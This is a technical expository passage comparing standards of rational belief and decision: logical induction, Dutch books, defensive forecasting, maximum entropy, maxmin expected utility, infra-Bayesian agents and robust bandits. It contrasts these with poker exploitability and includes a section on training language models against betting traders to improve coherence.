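An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but each also gets a small allowance every round, which might be 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so it keeps getting new chances. This method needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet both conditions within the hypotheses' own time limit.

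If some option reliably pays at least L, and an efficient program can identify it, the agent earns at least L on average in the long run. An agent that can always refuse to bet therefore cannot keep losing to Dutch books. Its beliefs may still be incoherent, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether modifying their conditions would imply coherence.

Their standard also differs from requiring no regret. Suppose one option pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation and 0 if it does not. An agent that cannot randomise gets nothing whenever it chooses the second option, so the theory requires it to choose the first almost every time and earn 0.5. But the second option would then have paid 1, so the agent has a regret of 0.5 per round. Alternating between the options would halve its regret, but also its earnings. It could eliminate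 regret by randomising if the environment could not predict its choices, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires this.

Because the theory does not require randomising, it gives weak protection in games like poker. Each player is guaranteed only what it could secure with a fixed action. For the bettor in the bluffing game, that is 0.5, below the game's value of 0.75. When two such agents play each other, their average results can come close to any outcome that gives both more than this minimum. These agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no-regret learners end up betraying each other.

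### Training language models against a trader

Dragonevskiy's 2026 paper applies a simpler version of these ideas to language models, using traders who may combine only a few claims. The model's probability for a claim is how likely the model is to answer "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. A trader can then bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same question worded in two different ways.

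In tests on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the models' probabilities were nearly coherent when all the questions had the same format. Bets across different formats, or on claims and their negations, earned a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The largest profits came from the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts it was unsure about.

Dragonevskiy argues that the usual way of training language models causes some of this. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes in a formal style 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A trader can buy a ticket at 0.30, sell one at 0.70 and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More training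 text would not change these probabilities, because style is evidence about the author and the model correctly predicts how each style of text continues. But a user's style is not evidence about the claim, so the two answers should match.

Training a model to reduce the trader's profits cut the profit from negation bets by a factor of about 100. However, a model can also defeat such a trader by giving every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5, and half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. Without the trader, the calibration term reduced the profit from negation bets by a factor of about 2.4, but the improvement across formats came from the trader. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model had almost no measured incoherence, but it was also almost completely certain about most claims.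 Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to this overconfidence, and reports that the training did not reduce factual errors.

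## How belief can be chosen as a strategy against Nature

Forecasters and markets have to defend their probabilities against people who bet on them, but statisticians also study decisions with no human opponent. In robust Bayesian choice, a decision maker knows only that the true probability distribution lies in some set, and chooses the action whose worst-case expected loss over that set is smallest. This treats the decision as a zero-sum game in which Nature picks a distribution from the set and wins whatever the decision maker loses. Nature isn't really trying to win, but planning as if it were limits the expected loss under every distribution in the set, just as an equilibrium poker strategy limits it against every opponent.

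### A forecast with a limited worst case

Suppose a forecaster knows that a bent coin lands heads with a chance between 0.6 and 0.9. The forecaster announces a probability q of heads and then suffers a logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ q bits after heads and −log₂(1 − q) bits after tails. Someone who knew the true chance p would do best to announce it, and would lose on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

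This is the coin's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the coin is. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way.

| Forecast | Expected loss if the true chance is 0.6 | Expected loss if it is 0.9 | Largest excess over the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.795 | 0.326 |
| 0.75 | 1.049 | 0.574 | 0.105 |
| 0.761 | 1.063 | 0.561 | 0.092 |
| The true chance | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0 |

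A forecast of 0.6 keeps the expected loss to at most 0.971 bits. Every other forecast has a higher maximum, because it loses more than 0.971 bits on average when the true chance is 0.6. A forecast of 0.75, the middle of the range, can have an expected loss as high as 1.049 bits. But if the true chance is 0.9, the cautious forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.795 bits, while a forecast of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.469. Similarly, an equilibrium poker player wins less than possible from a weak opponent.

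### Why maximum entropy is the cautious choice

Of all the chances between 0.6 and 0.9, 0.6 also has the highest entropy. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended that people who know only part of a distribution assume the one with the highest entropy that fits what they know. Philosophers and statisticians have disputed his reasons ever since. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a reason based on games, which it traces to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979. Under logarithmic loss, the maximum-entropy distribution is the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss, provided the set of possible distributions is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its limits and every mixture of its members.

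The proof is shortest when the forecaster knows only the average of some quantity t(x), such as the number of wet days in a weekend. Under mild conditions, the set then contains a distribution p* of the form

p*(x) = exp(α₀ + α t(x)),

so that the logarithmic loss from forecasting p* is a constant plus a multiple of t(x). The rest takes three steps:

1. Every distribution in the set gives t(x) the same average, so forecasting p* has the same expected loss under all of them. This loss equals the entropy of p*, written H*.
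2. The entropy of any distribution P in the set is the smallest expected loss that any forecast can have when P is true. Forecasting p* loses H* under P, so the entropy of P is at most H*. Therefore p* has the highest entropy in the set.
3. Any other forecast loses more than H* when p* is true, so its worst case is above H*. The worst case of p* is exactly H*.

If weekends have 10/7 wet days on average, the cautious forecast gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to zero, one and two wet days. Its loss in bits is 2.81 minus the number of wet days, so it averages 1.38 bits even if no weekend has exactly one wet day. Similarly, the equilibrium bettor's winnings in the bluffing game did not depend on how often the opponent called.

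The set of possible chances has to be convex. Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of heads is exactly 0.1 or 0.9. Both have the same entropy, but forecasting either one risks a loss of 3 bits. Forecasting 0.5 limits the loss to 1 bit, even though the true chance cannot be 0.5.

Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other losses by defining an entropy for each, equal to the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution. This entropy does not always identify the best action. Suppose someone has to guess how a coin whose bias is completely unknown will land, and only being right or wrong matters. Nature's best choice is a fair coin, against which every guess does equally well. But only choosing heads or tails with equal probability limits the chance of error to one half for every coin. The caller in the bluffing game has the same problem.

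### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that a cautious person should instead limit regret. Regret here is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss attainable for the true distribution. In the coin example, the minimax-regret forecast is 0.761, and its regret is at most 0.092 bits. The regret of the 0.6 forecast can be as high as 0.326 bits.

Grünwald and Dawid show that the same theory applies when the loss is regret, except that Nature now randomises. In the example, Nature picks a chance of heads of 0.9 with probability 0.54 and 0.6 otherwise, so the overall chance of heads is 0.761. The forecaster's regret of 0.092 then equals the value of finding out which chance Nature picked.

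One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose action A earns 10 in one state of the world and 0 in another, while B earns 4 and 5. A falls at most 5 short of the better action and B at most 6, so minimax regret favours A. Now add an action C that earns 0 and 9 in the same two states. A can then fall 9 short, while B still falls at most 6 short, so minimax regret favours B. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case payoff gives B both times.

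### Maxmin expected utility

Some people choose as if they had a set of probabilities in mind. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. People win $100 if they correctly bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single distribution explains this, because black and red would both need a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

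Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that such people consider a set C of probability distributions and judge each act f by its worst case,

J(f) = min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P.

If C includes every probability of black from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour guarantees only a 30 percent chance of the prize.

They prove that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard and require preferences that are consistently ordered, continuous, and favourable to any act that does at least as well in every state. The other two concern mixtures, in which a random device decides between two acts:

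- Uncertainty aversion means that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In the unknown urn, tossing a coin to choose the colour gives exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.
- Certainty independence means that mixing two acts with the same sure prospect never reverses a person's preference between them. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any act, which would rule out the benefit from hedging in the urn.

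Apart from the trivial case of a person who is indifferent between all acts, the preferences determine C uniquely.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that theories of this kind fail to justify Ellsberg's choices as rational. Nehring agrees, and proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. He argues that robust choice depends on the context and can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency.

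### When Nature makes its choice

If the decision maker learns something before acting, it matters when Nature chooses. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example that can be restated in terms of weather. A forecaster has to guess whether it will rain, knowing that the chance is 2/3. The forecaster also has a barometer that reads high or low, but doesn't know how its readings relate to rain. The forecaster's set of probabilities therefore contains every joint distribution of readings and weather in which the chance of rain is 2/3.

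Before the forecaster looks at the barometer, their best plan is to guess rain whatever it reads, which is wrong one time in three under every distribution in the set. If the barometer reads high, the standard update is to condition every distribution on that reading. A high reading always means rain in some distributions and never does in others, so the chance of rain could now be anything from 0 to 1. The guess with the best worst case is then a coin flip, which is wrong half the time. A low reading has the same effect, so the forecaster knows in advance that they will abandon the better plan after looking. Grünwald and Halpern call this time inconsistency.

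A trader can exploit a forecaster who updates this way without planning ahead. Before the reading, a ticket on rain is worth 2/3 under every distribution, so the forecaster will buy one for 0.66. After either reading, the ticket's worst-case value is 0, so the forecaster will sell it back for 0.01. The trader makes 0.65 whatever the barometer reads and whether or not it rains.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency with two games against a bookie who plays Nature's part. If the bookie must choose a distribution before the barometer reading, the equilibrium strategy is to ignore the barometer. If the bookie chooses afterwards, the equilibrium strategy is to condition and flip the coin. Reading the barometer can make the forecaster worse off in this second game because the bookie sees the reading too and may gain more from it. Each strategy is consistent within its own game, and the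 inconsistency arises when the forecaster plans for one game and then plays the other. The first game seems to suit a real barometer better, since a barometer's relation to the weather does not change when someone reads it.

The two games lead to the same decisions if the set is "rectangular", a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider formulated in 2003. A rectangular set contains every distribution that can be built by combining the chances of the readings from one member with the chances of rain after each reading from any others. The barometer set isn't rectangular. In one of its distributions a high reading always means dry weather, and in another a low reading does, but a distribution that combined the two would mean that it never rains. Making the set rectangular would add every possible distribution, and the forecaster would lose the one thing they knew, the 2/3 chance of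 rain.

Besides conditioning on the information or ignoring it, a forecaster can sort the observations into groups and condition on the group. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern 2007) proves that an update rule is guaranteed to be calibrated if and only if it works this way. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, however, no such rule gives the best worst-case result, so a forecaster may have to choose between that result and calibration.

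### An update that keeps to the plan

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, avoids time inconsistency by updating beliefs differently. An ordinary Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong if the true environment is not among its hypotheses. No agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains itself and others like it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that describes the world only partly. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

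Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the update. Each member of the belief set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a policy with reward f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

After an observation, the agent removes the histories that the observation rules out and adds to b what the policy would have earned in them. It then rescales the whole set together, whereas ordinary conditioning rescales each distribution separately.

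In the barometer example, suppose a right guess earns 1, and the agent plans to guess rain on a low reading. After a high reading, guessing rain is worth the probability of "high and rain" plus an offset, the probability of "low and rain". The sum is 2/3 in every distribution. Flipping a coin instead is worth only 1/3 if all the rain comes with high readings and all the dry weather with low ones. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, and for the same reason would not sell the ticket back for 0.01. However, the update depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done after the other reading, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals can reach different beliefs.

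### Learning the set

An agent can also learn which credal set describes its environment. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with an unknown credal set. In each round, an adversary chooses a distribution from the chosen arm's credal set. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the value of this zero-sum game, which is the most an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets but not the adversary's choices.

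Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a wide class of problems. For a hypothesis M that is true of the environment, regret after T rounds is

T × (highest worst-case reward under M) − (expected total reward).

This is an easier target than the best action in hindsight, the usual standard in adversarial learning. In some multi-step problems, regret against that standard must grow exponentially with the number of steps per episode.

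Their algorithm predicts using a market, an idea partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions stray from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit reliably, because that bettor's wealth would eventually exceed the total. With 1,000 hypotheses, this keeps the market's total error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, below about 12 with 99 percent probability, regardless of the number of rounds.

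The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose an arm pays 0.8 on average, and the true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7. A prediction of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too optimistic, and only the pessimist profits from correcting it.

For robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, regret over T episodes grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound becomes about 10 times as large, and the old one about 22 times. However, the algorithm may take far too long to run, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

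In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave an efficient algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem, in which the arms and outcomes are points in two balls and linear equations limit the average outcome for each arm. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents the average outcomes it has learned to expect. It picks the arm that looks best in the worst case, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the results fall too far outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

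The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. In the hard versions, finding the best arm can be difficult even when the agent already knows the credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

### Experiments with robust agents

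Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in May 2026, for problems where the situation doesn't change between rounds. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when given only ordinary probabilities.

Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the allowed range. The comparison is weak because, as they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

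The agent also solved a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent left the $1 whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in random order. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The robust agent assigned no probabilities to the "safe" and "risky" worlds, and planned for the worse of the two.

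| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Robust | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Robust | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The robust agent did much better than a Bayesian with a very bad prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian with a good prior. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, and the figures imply runs of 100 rounds, so the robust agent chose the worse arm almost every time. The Bayesian would have lower average regret even with the rare risky worlds included. The title's claim that these agents outperform classical ones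 therefore holds for worst cases, and mainly against agents with badly wrong priors.

### The choice of the set

A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that the answer depends on a set someone has to choose, often arbitrarily. If the forecaster with the bent coin lowers the bottom of the range from 0.6 to 0.5, the cautious forecast also falls to 0.5, however unlikely the added values are. The minimax regret forecast falls only from 0.761 to 0.715, but it also depends on the top of the range.

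Some critics would prefer soft boundaries, with each distribution belonging to the set to some degree. Grünwald and Halpern point out that these degrees can be used as weights to combine the distributions into one, which leads back to ordinary Bayesian choice. They add that hard boundaries are sometimes natural. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, the host never opens the door that hides the prize, so the probability that he does is exactly zero. This is a good reply for games with known rules, but a range like "between 0.6 and 0.9" rarely comes from a rule that sets exact limits.

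They also argue that worst-case choice is less pessimistic than people think, because it often agrees with Bayesian choice under a maximum-entropy prior. In the Monty Hall problem, worst-case choice gives the usual solution. This answers the objection that it is too pessimistic, but the objection that it is arbitrary remains, because the maximum-entropy distribution depends on the same set.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set of priors comes from a person's preferences, so it is no more arbitrary than a subjective prior. But the axioms do not guarantee that the set is sensible, just as coherence does not guarantee a sensible prior.

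The learners in Appel and Kosoy's theory start with many candidate hypotheses, and their guarantee applies to every hypothesis that is true of the environment. If a vague hypothesis and a precise one are both true, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the better of the two guarantees. Adding vague hypotheses therefore does not lower the long-run guarantee, whereas widening a single fixed set can. Someone still has to choose the list of hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but a long list adds little prediction error. With a thousand times as many hypotheses, the limit on the market's total error rises only from about 12 to 19.

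## Where poker exploitability and non-exploitable belief differ

A poker strategy σ₁ is unexploitable if, for every opposing strategy σ₂,

u₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≤ v₂,

where v₂ is the opponent's game value. The logical induction criterion has a similar form. For every polynomial-time trader whose possible losses are limited, there is some amount B that the trader's net worth never exceeds in any plausible world. Both standards limit what any opponent in some class can win. In poker the limit is the same for every opponent, while B can vary from trader to trader.

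Several authors have described belief as a game. Vovk and colleagues set a forecaster against a bettor, and Grünwald and Dawid set a decision maker against Nature. Grünwald and Halpern prove that an agent in a Nash equilibrium with the bookie in their game must use a rule with the best possible worst case. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their criterion with the Dutch book standard. Comparing these games with poker programs goes beyond this work, so the points about poker below are inferences from the definitions and proofs.

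| | Equilibrium poker strategy | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What can happen | Everything in a known game tree | Every labelling of sentences that fits the theorems so far |
| Opponents | All legal strategies | Polynomial-time traders |
| Breaking even | The game value | Zero |
| Opponent's computing power | Unlimited | Less than the market's |
| What counts as a loss | An average per hand | A total that grows without limit |
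| Can be true or false | No | Yes |

### Known rules and unknown worlds

Poker exploitability is a maximum over a game tree that contains every card, bet and payoff. If the tree leaves something out, the guarantee against exploitation can fail, as it did for programs that faced bet sizes missing from their abstractions. People want a standard for belief largely because they have no complete tree; a weather forecaster's model, for example, may omit whatever causes the rain.

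But the forecasting game itself has complete rules. Each round has two possible outcomes, and the bettor's gain is always s(y − p). The defensive forecaster's guarantee holds for any sequence of rainy and dry days, just as an equilibrium player's guarantee holds however the opponent plays. Perdomo and Recht distinguish calculating how often something has happened from assuming that the future will resemble the past, two things forecasters often confuse. The calculation and its guarantees don't need that assumption. A forecaster therefore has to know which outcomes are possible, but not what causes them.

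A logical inductor starts with every way of labelling sentences true or false, so the correct labelling is always among them, and the list of theorems only removes wrong ones. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic facts need not be mathematical. They could be the bits of a webcam image, and the market would then learn to predict the feed. But the list must never contradict itself, because it would then rule out every labelling, and no later trade could count as exploitation, however bad the prices were.

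Choosing for the worst case over a fixed set of probabilities is more like using an abstraction in poker. In the bent-coin example, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of at most 0.971 bits if the true chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9, but 1.146 bits if the true chance is 0.3.

Standards for belief also cover situations that depend on what the agent is about to do, whereas the deck in poker does not depend on a player's next move. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5. Suppose an agent knows every logical fact, including its own choice, and always takes the better option. If it is going to take the sure 0.5, it knows the other option would pay 1, so it takes that one. If it is going to take the other option, it knows it will get nothing, so it takes the 0.5. No such agent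 can exist, and the usual theory of rational choice gives no answer. Oesterheld and colleagues see the same difficulty in games between players who reason about each other, especially AI players who know each other's source code. Their theory and logical induction both allow for an environment that refers to the agent.

### Opponents who want to win

Grünwald and Dawid treat decisions under uncertainty as a zero-sum game even though they assume that Nature takes no account of what the decision maker does. The mathematics depends on the payoffs, not on anyone's motives. They stay neutral on whether a person should plan for the worst, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. A poker player has a better reason to plan for the worst, because an opponent who finds a weakness will use it.

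Imagining traders is easier to justify than imagining a hostile Nature, because the traders can serve purely as a test of someone's beliefs. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* describes an admittedly ideal and artificial scenario in which a person announces odds and accepts bets of any size at them. A cunning bettor knows the odds but has no information about the world that the person lacks. If this bettor can still guarantee a profit, the fault must lie in the odds, even if the person never meets such a bettor.

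The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the argument leaves open what kind of problem a sure loss is. The financial interpretation is weak, because someone who never gambles loses no money. A better interpretation is that the loss reveals a conflict in the person's beliefs. Someone who gives two rival candidates a 70 percent chance each of winning has made a mistake whether or not they bet.

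Poker researchers use attackers in much the same way. The team calculated Cepheus's exploitability, 0.986 mbb/game, from its strategy; nobody ever won at that rate against it. Local best response and the attacks on KataGo are also tests that researchers ran on their own computers.

The attackers in these tests have different information. The bettor in a Dutch book knows only the odds, and so can expose inconsistency but not ignorance. Local best response has access to the poker program's whole strategy but not its cards. A trader in a logical inductor's market may have facts that the market's prices don't yet reflect, because any finite list of truths can be built into the trader's program. A finite list earns only a finite profit, but a trader with a pattern that keeps producing truths can profit repeatedly, and so can expose ignorance too.

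Vovk and colleagues use betting games both to test forecasts and to derive a method of forecasting. When they test forecasts, Skeptic plays against a team made up of Forecaster and Reality. When they derive a forecasting method, Forecaster plays alone against Skeptic and Reality. The method has to work even if Reality helps Skeptic, but nobody has to believe that Reality actually does so.

This defence does not extend to worst-case choice, because an action chosen for its worst case often sacrifices payoff in ordinary conditions, while prices can pass the traders' tests without being pessimistic. The robust agent that guarded against a rare catastrophe gave up 0.4 per round in safe worlds, and would have done so even if Nature were not adversarial.

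### What counts as breaking even

The equilibrium bettor in the bluffing game is guaranteed 0.75 per hand, and an equilibrium player can win more than the game value when an opponent makes the errors called gifts. Setting non-exploitable prices brings no such income. In Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, every trade is worth exactly zero at the prices on the day it is made, so a trader who buys three shares at 0.40 pays 1.20 for shares the market values at 1.20. The criterion requires only that traders do not win without limit.

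This difference is smaller than it looks. Two-player poker also has a value of zero when averaged over both seats, and traders lose money through their errors, just as poker players do through gifts. Someone who buys a share of "1 + 1 = 3" for 0.05 will lose 0.05 to the market maker. The criterion doesn't count this gain, but the algorithm uses traders' losses. Once a copy of a trader has lost its whole budget in some plausible world, it stops trading, which leaves more influence over prices to the traders who have done better. The market's gain from bad traders is therefore more accurate prices, rather than the chips an equilibrium poker player wins from bad opponents.

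Both standards also need a rule that stops the player from sitting out. If poker had no forced bets, a player who folded every hand would be unexploitable, since no opponent could make them lose a chip. With forced bets, this strategy loses 750 mbb/game. Similarly, the betting standards require the reasoner to buy or sell at the announced prices. A person who could refuse every bet would be safe with any beliefs, however inconsistent. Real people can refuse, which is another reason to treat the bets as tests.

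Standards for choosing actions have baselines more like poker's. The cautious forecaster of the bent coin is guaranteed a minimum result, and does better if the true chance of heads is above 0.6. Because nature is not an adversary, conditions are often better than the worst case, and the forecaster gains from this as a poker player gains from an opponent's errors. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent also has a guaranteed minimum that it can exceed.

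### Who has to move first

A poker player can reveal an equilibrium strategy before the opponent chooses a reply and remain unexploitable, but a forecaster who has to announce a single number first can be exploited. If Forecaster says 0.5, Skeptic can pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and Reality can make it rain, so Skeptic gains 0.5. The defensive forecaster avoids this because Skeptic must reveal a betting rule first. *Predictions as statements and decisions* shows that Skeptic only needs to reveal the rule for the current round, not a whole strategy. The proof uses a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which is related to the theorem that establishes the value of a poker game.

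Randomised forecasts are closer to a published poker strategy, because Forecaster can announce the probability of each possible forecast before Reality chooses the outcome. But even in Vovk's randomised version, Skeptic must announce a rule before Forecaster moves.

A trader whose rule is known is fairly easy to defeat. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that for every trading program in its setting, there is a market in which any position the program takes loses money. Each of these markets is built for one trader and observes that trader's orders, which the paper notes no real market has to do. A logical inductor has the harder task of finding one sequence of prices that works against all polynomial-time traders at once. It can do this because it simulates the traders before setting the prices.

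A logical inductor's algorithm can be made public without requiring real opponents to submit a rule, because every polynomial-time trader is already on its list. Publishing all its future prices, however, would ruin the guarantee. Consider again the sentence "My price on day n is below 0.50", with a new version for each day, and suppose a trader could look up the price before writing its order. If the price is going to be 0.49, the sentence is true, and the trader buys one share and gains 0.51. If the price is going to be 0.50 or more, the sentence is false, and the trader sells one share and gains at least 0.50. Each order is a fixed number, so it satisfies the rule that strategies must be continuous. By waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, the trader can repeat this forever at limited risk. A poker player, by contrast, loses nothing by publishing every probability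 in an equilibrium strategy.

In this respect the market is more like a no-regret learner than a precomputed equilibrium, since the market and the learner both respond round by round. Defensive forecasting also uses almost the same mathematics as regret matching. A regret matcher chooses its strategy so that the latest changes in regret are at right angles to the positive regrets so far. In Perdomo and Recht's general method, the forecaster keeps running totals of past errors and chooses each forecast so that, whatever happens, the products of the new errors and the matching totals add up to zero or less. As with regret matching, this limits how fast the totals can grow. If each round's errors form a vector of length at most M, the average error vector after T rounds has length at most M/√T. Perdomo and Recht also cite a proof that a broad form of no-regret learning is equivalent to Blackwell's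 theorem about steering averages.

*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) uses the forecaster's lemma to compete with a group of experts. The experts' advice may depend on the forecast, as long as it does so continuously. For instance, an expert could always recommend a number slightly closer to 0.5 than Forecaster's forecast.

A regret matcher chooses its move without information about its opponent's current move, while the defensive forecaster is given the betting rule before it makes its forecast. CFR is also a no-regret learner, but because the game is finite, it can stop learning once its average strategy is good enough, and that strategy can be published. A logical inductor can never stop learning, because new theorems keep appearing and the algorithm adds another trader every day. If its prices froze, traders could exploit any price that later proofs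 showed to be wrong.

### How much computing each side needs

A trader who cannot look up the market's future prices could still calculate them by running the market's own program, given enough time, and then exploit the market with the same bets on "My price on day n is below 0.50". No computable market is therefore safe from every computable trader, and a market's guarantee covers only traders with less computing time than the market has. An exact poker equilibrium's guarantee holds regardless of the opponent's computing power. This difference remains when nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, but it matters less.

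In large games, class-relative exploitability is the closest match to the traders' standard. Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework does not require polynomial-time traders. Limiting the traders to linear time, for example, would give a less capable market that runs faster. Oesterheld and colleagues allow any class of hypotheses, such as three-layer neural networks or programs of up to 8 megabytes.

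Attackers trained with only a fraction of KataGo's computation were able to exploit it, so having more computing power than the attacker is not enough to prevent exploitation. The market avoids exploitation because it uses its extra time to run the traders themselves. KataGo's developers could train it against the attacks they had seen, but they could not run every attacker that someone might train.

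In a small enough poker game, researchers can compute an exact best response without trying every opponent in turn. The logical induction algorithm has no comparable shortcut and relies on brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical experiment, with a limited subject, a small collection of fast traders, and standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices. They leave open whether the result would learn logical patterns well. Dragonevskiy's training of language models against traders who combine only a few claims is similar, and both approaches give up most of the guarantee to run faster.

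### Losses per hand and losses in total

Exploitability is an average loss per hand. The logical induction criterion depends on whether a trader's total winnings have an upper limit. Either standard can be met when the other is not. Every trader in the table has limited possible losses.

| Trader's total winnings after n days | Long-run average per day | Exploits the market? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, all won on the first day | 0 | No |
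| √n | 0 | Yes |
| n/100 | 0.01 | Yes |

A trader who wins a million once and stops has not exploited the market. The trader in the second row does exploit the market, because its total winnings grow without limit, even though it wins only 1,000 in the first million days and its average winnings tend to zero. No-regret learners allow losses of this kind, since regret matching guarantees only that total regret grows no faster than √T. The logical induction criterion is therefore stricter than no-regret learning over an infinite future and much more lenient over any finite period.

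Garrabrant and colleagues' proof gives an idea of how lenient it can be. The firm that combines all the traders gains less than 1 in total, and the other copies can lose at most 2 between them. The copy of trader k with budget b therefore contributes less than 3 to the firm's gains. Since this copy has a weight of 2^(−k−b), its own winnings must stay below

3 × 2^(k+b).

For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of 10, the limit on winnings is about 3.2 billion. The trader may never win nearly that much, but the proof doesn't rule it out. By contrast, Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game applies from the first hand.

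Other standards for belief are closer to poker's. Defensive forecasting has error bounds for any number of rounds, and Oesterheld and colleagues' agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. Even so, Oesterheld and colleagues warn against expecting a theory of bounded reasoning to give the odds at which people should bet with their colleagues on an open conjecture. The agent has to learn to treat unpredictable digits of π as even bets, but it doesn't have to do so from the start.

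A poker program can also guarantee that its expected total winnings over a match don't fall below the game's value, provided it risks only what it has gained from its opponent's mistakes ("gifts"). The running total of those gains limits its risk much as budgets limit traders in the logical induction algorithm.

### Strategies, beliefs and truth

Bluffing with half of all worthless hands is a good strategy because of what it earns, and it is neither true nor false. A forecast of rain is supposed to tell people something about the weather, and it can fail to do that even if no bettor can exploit it.

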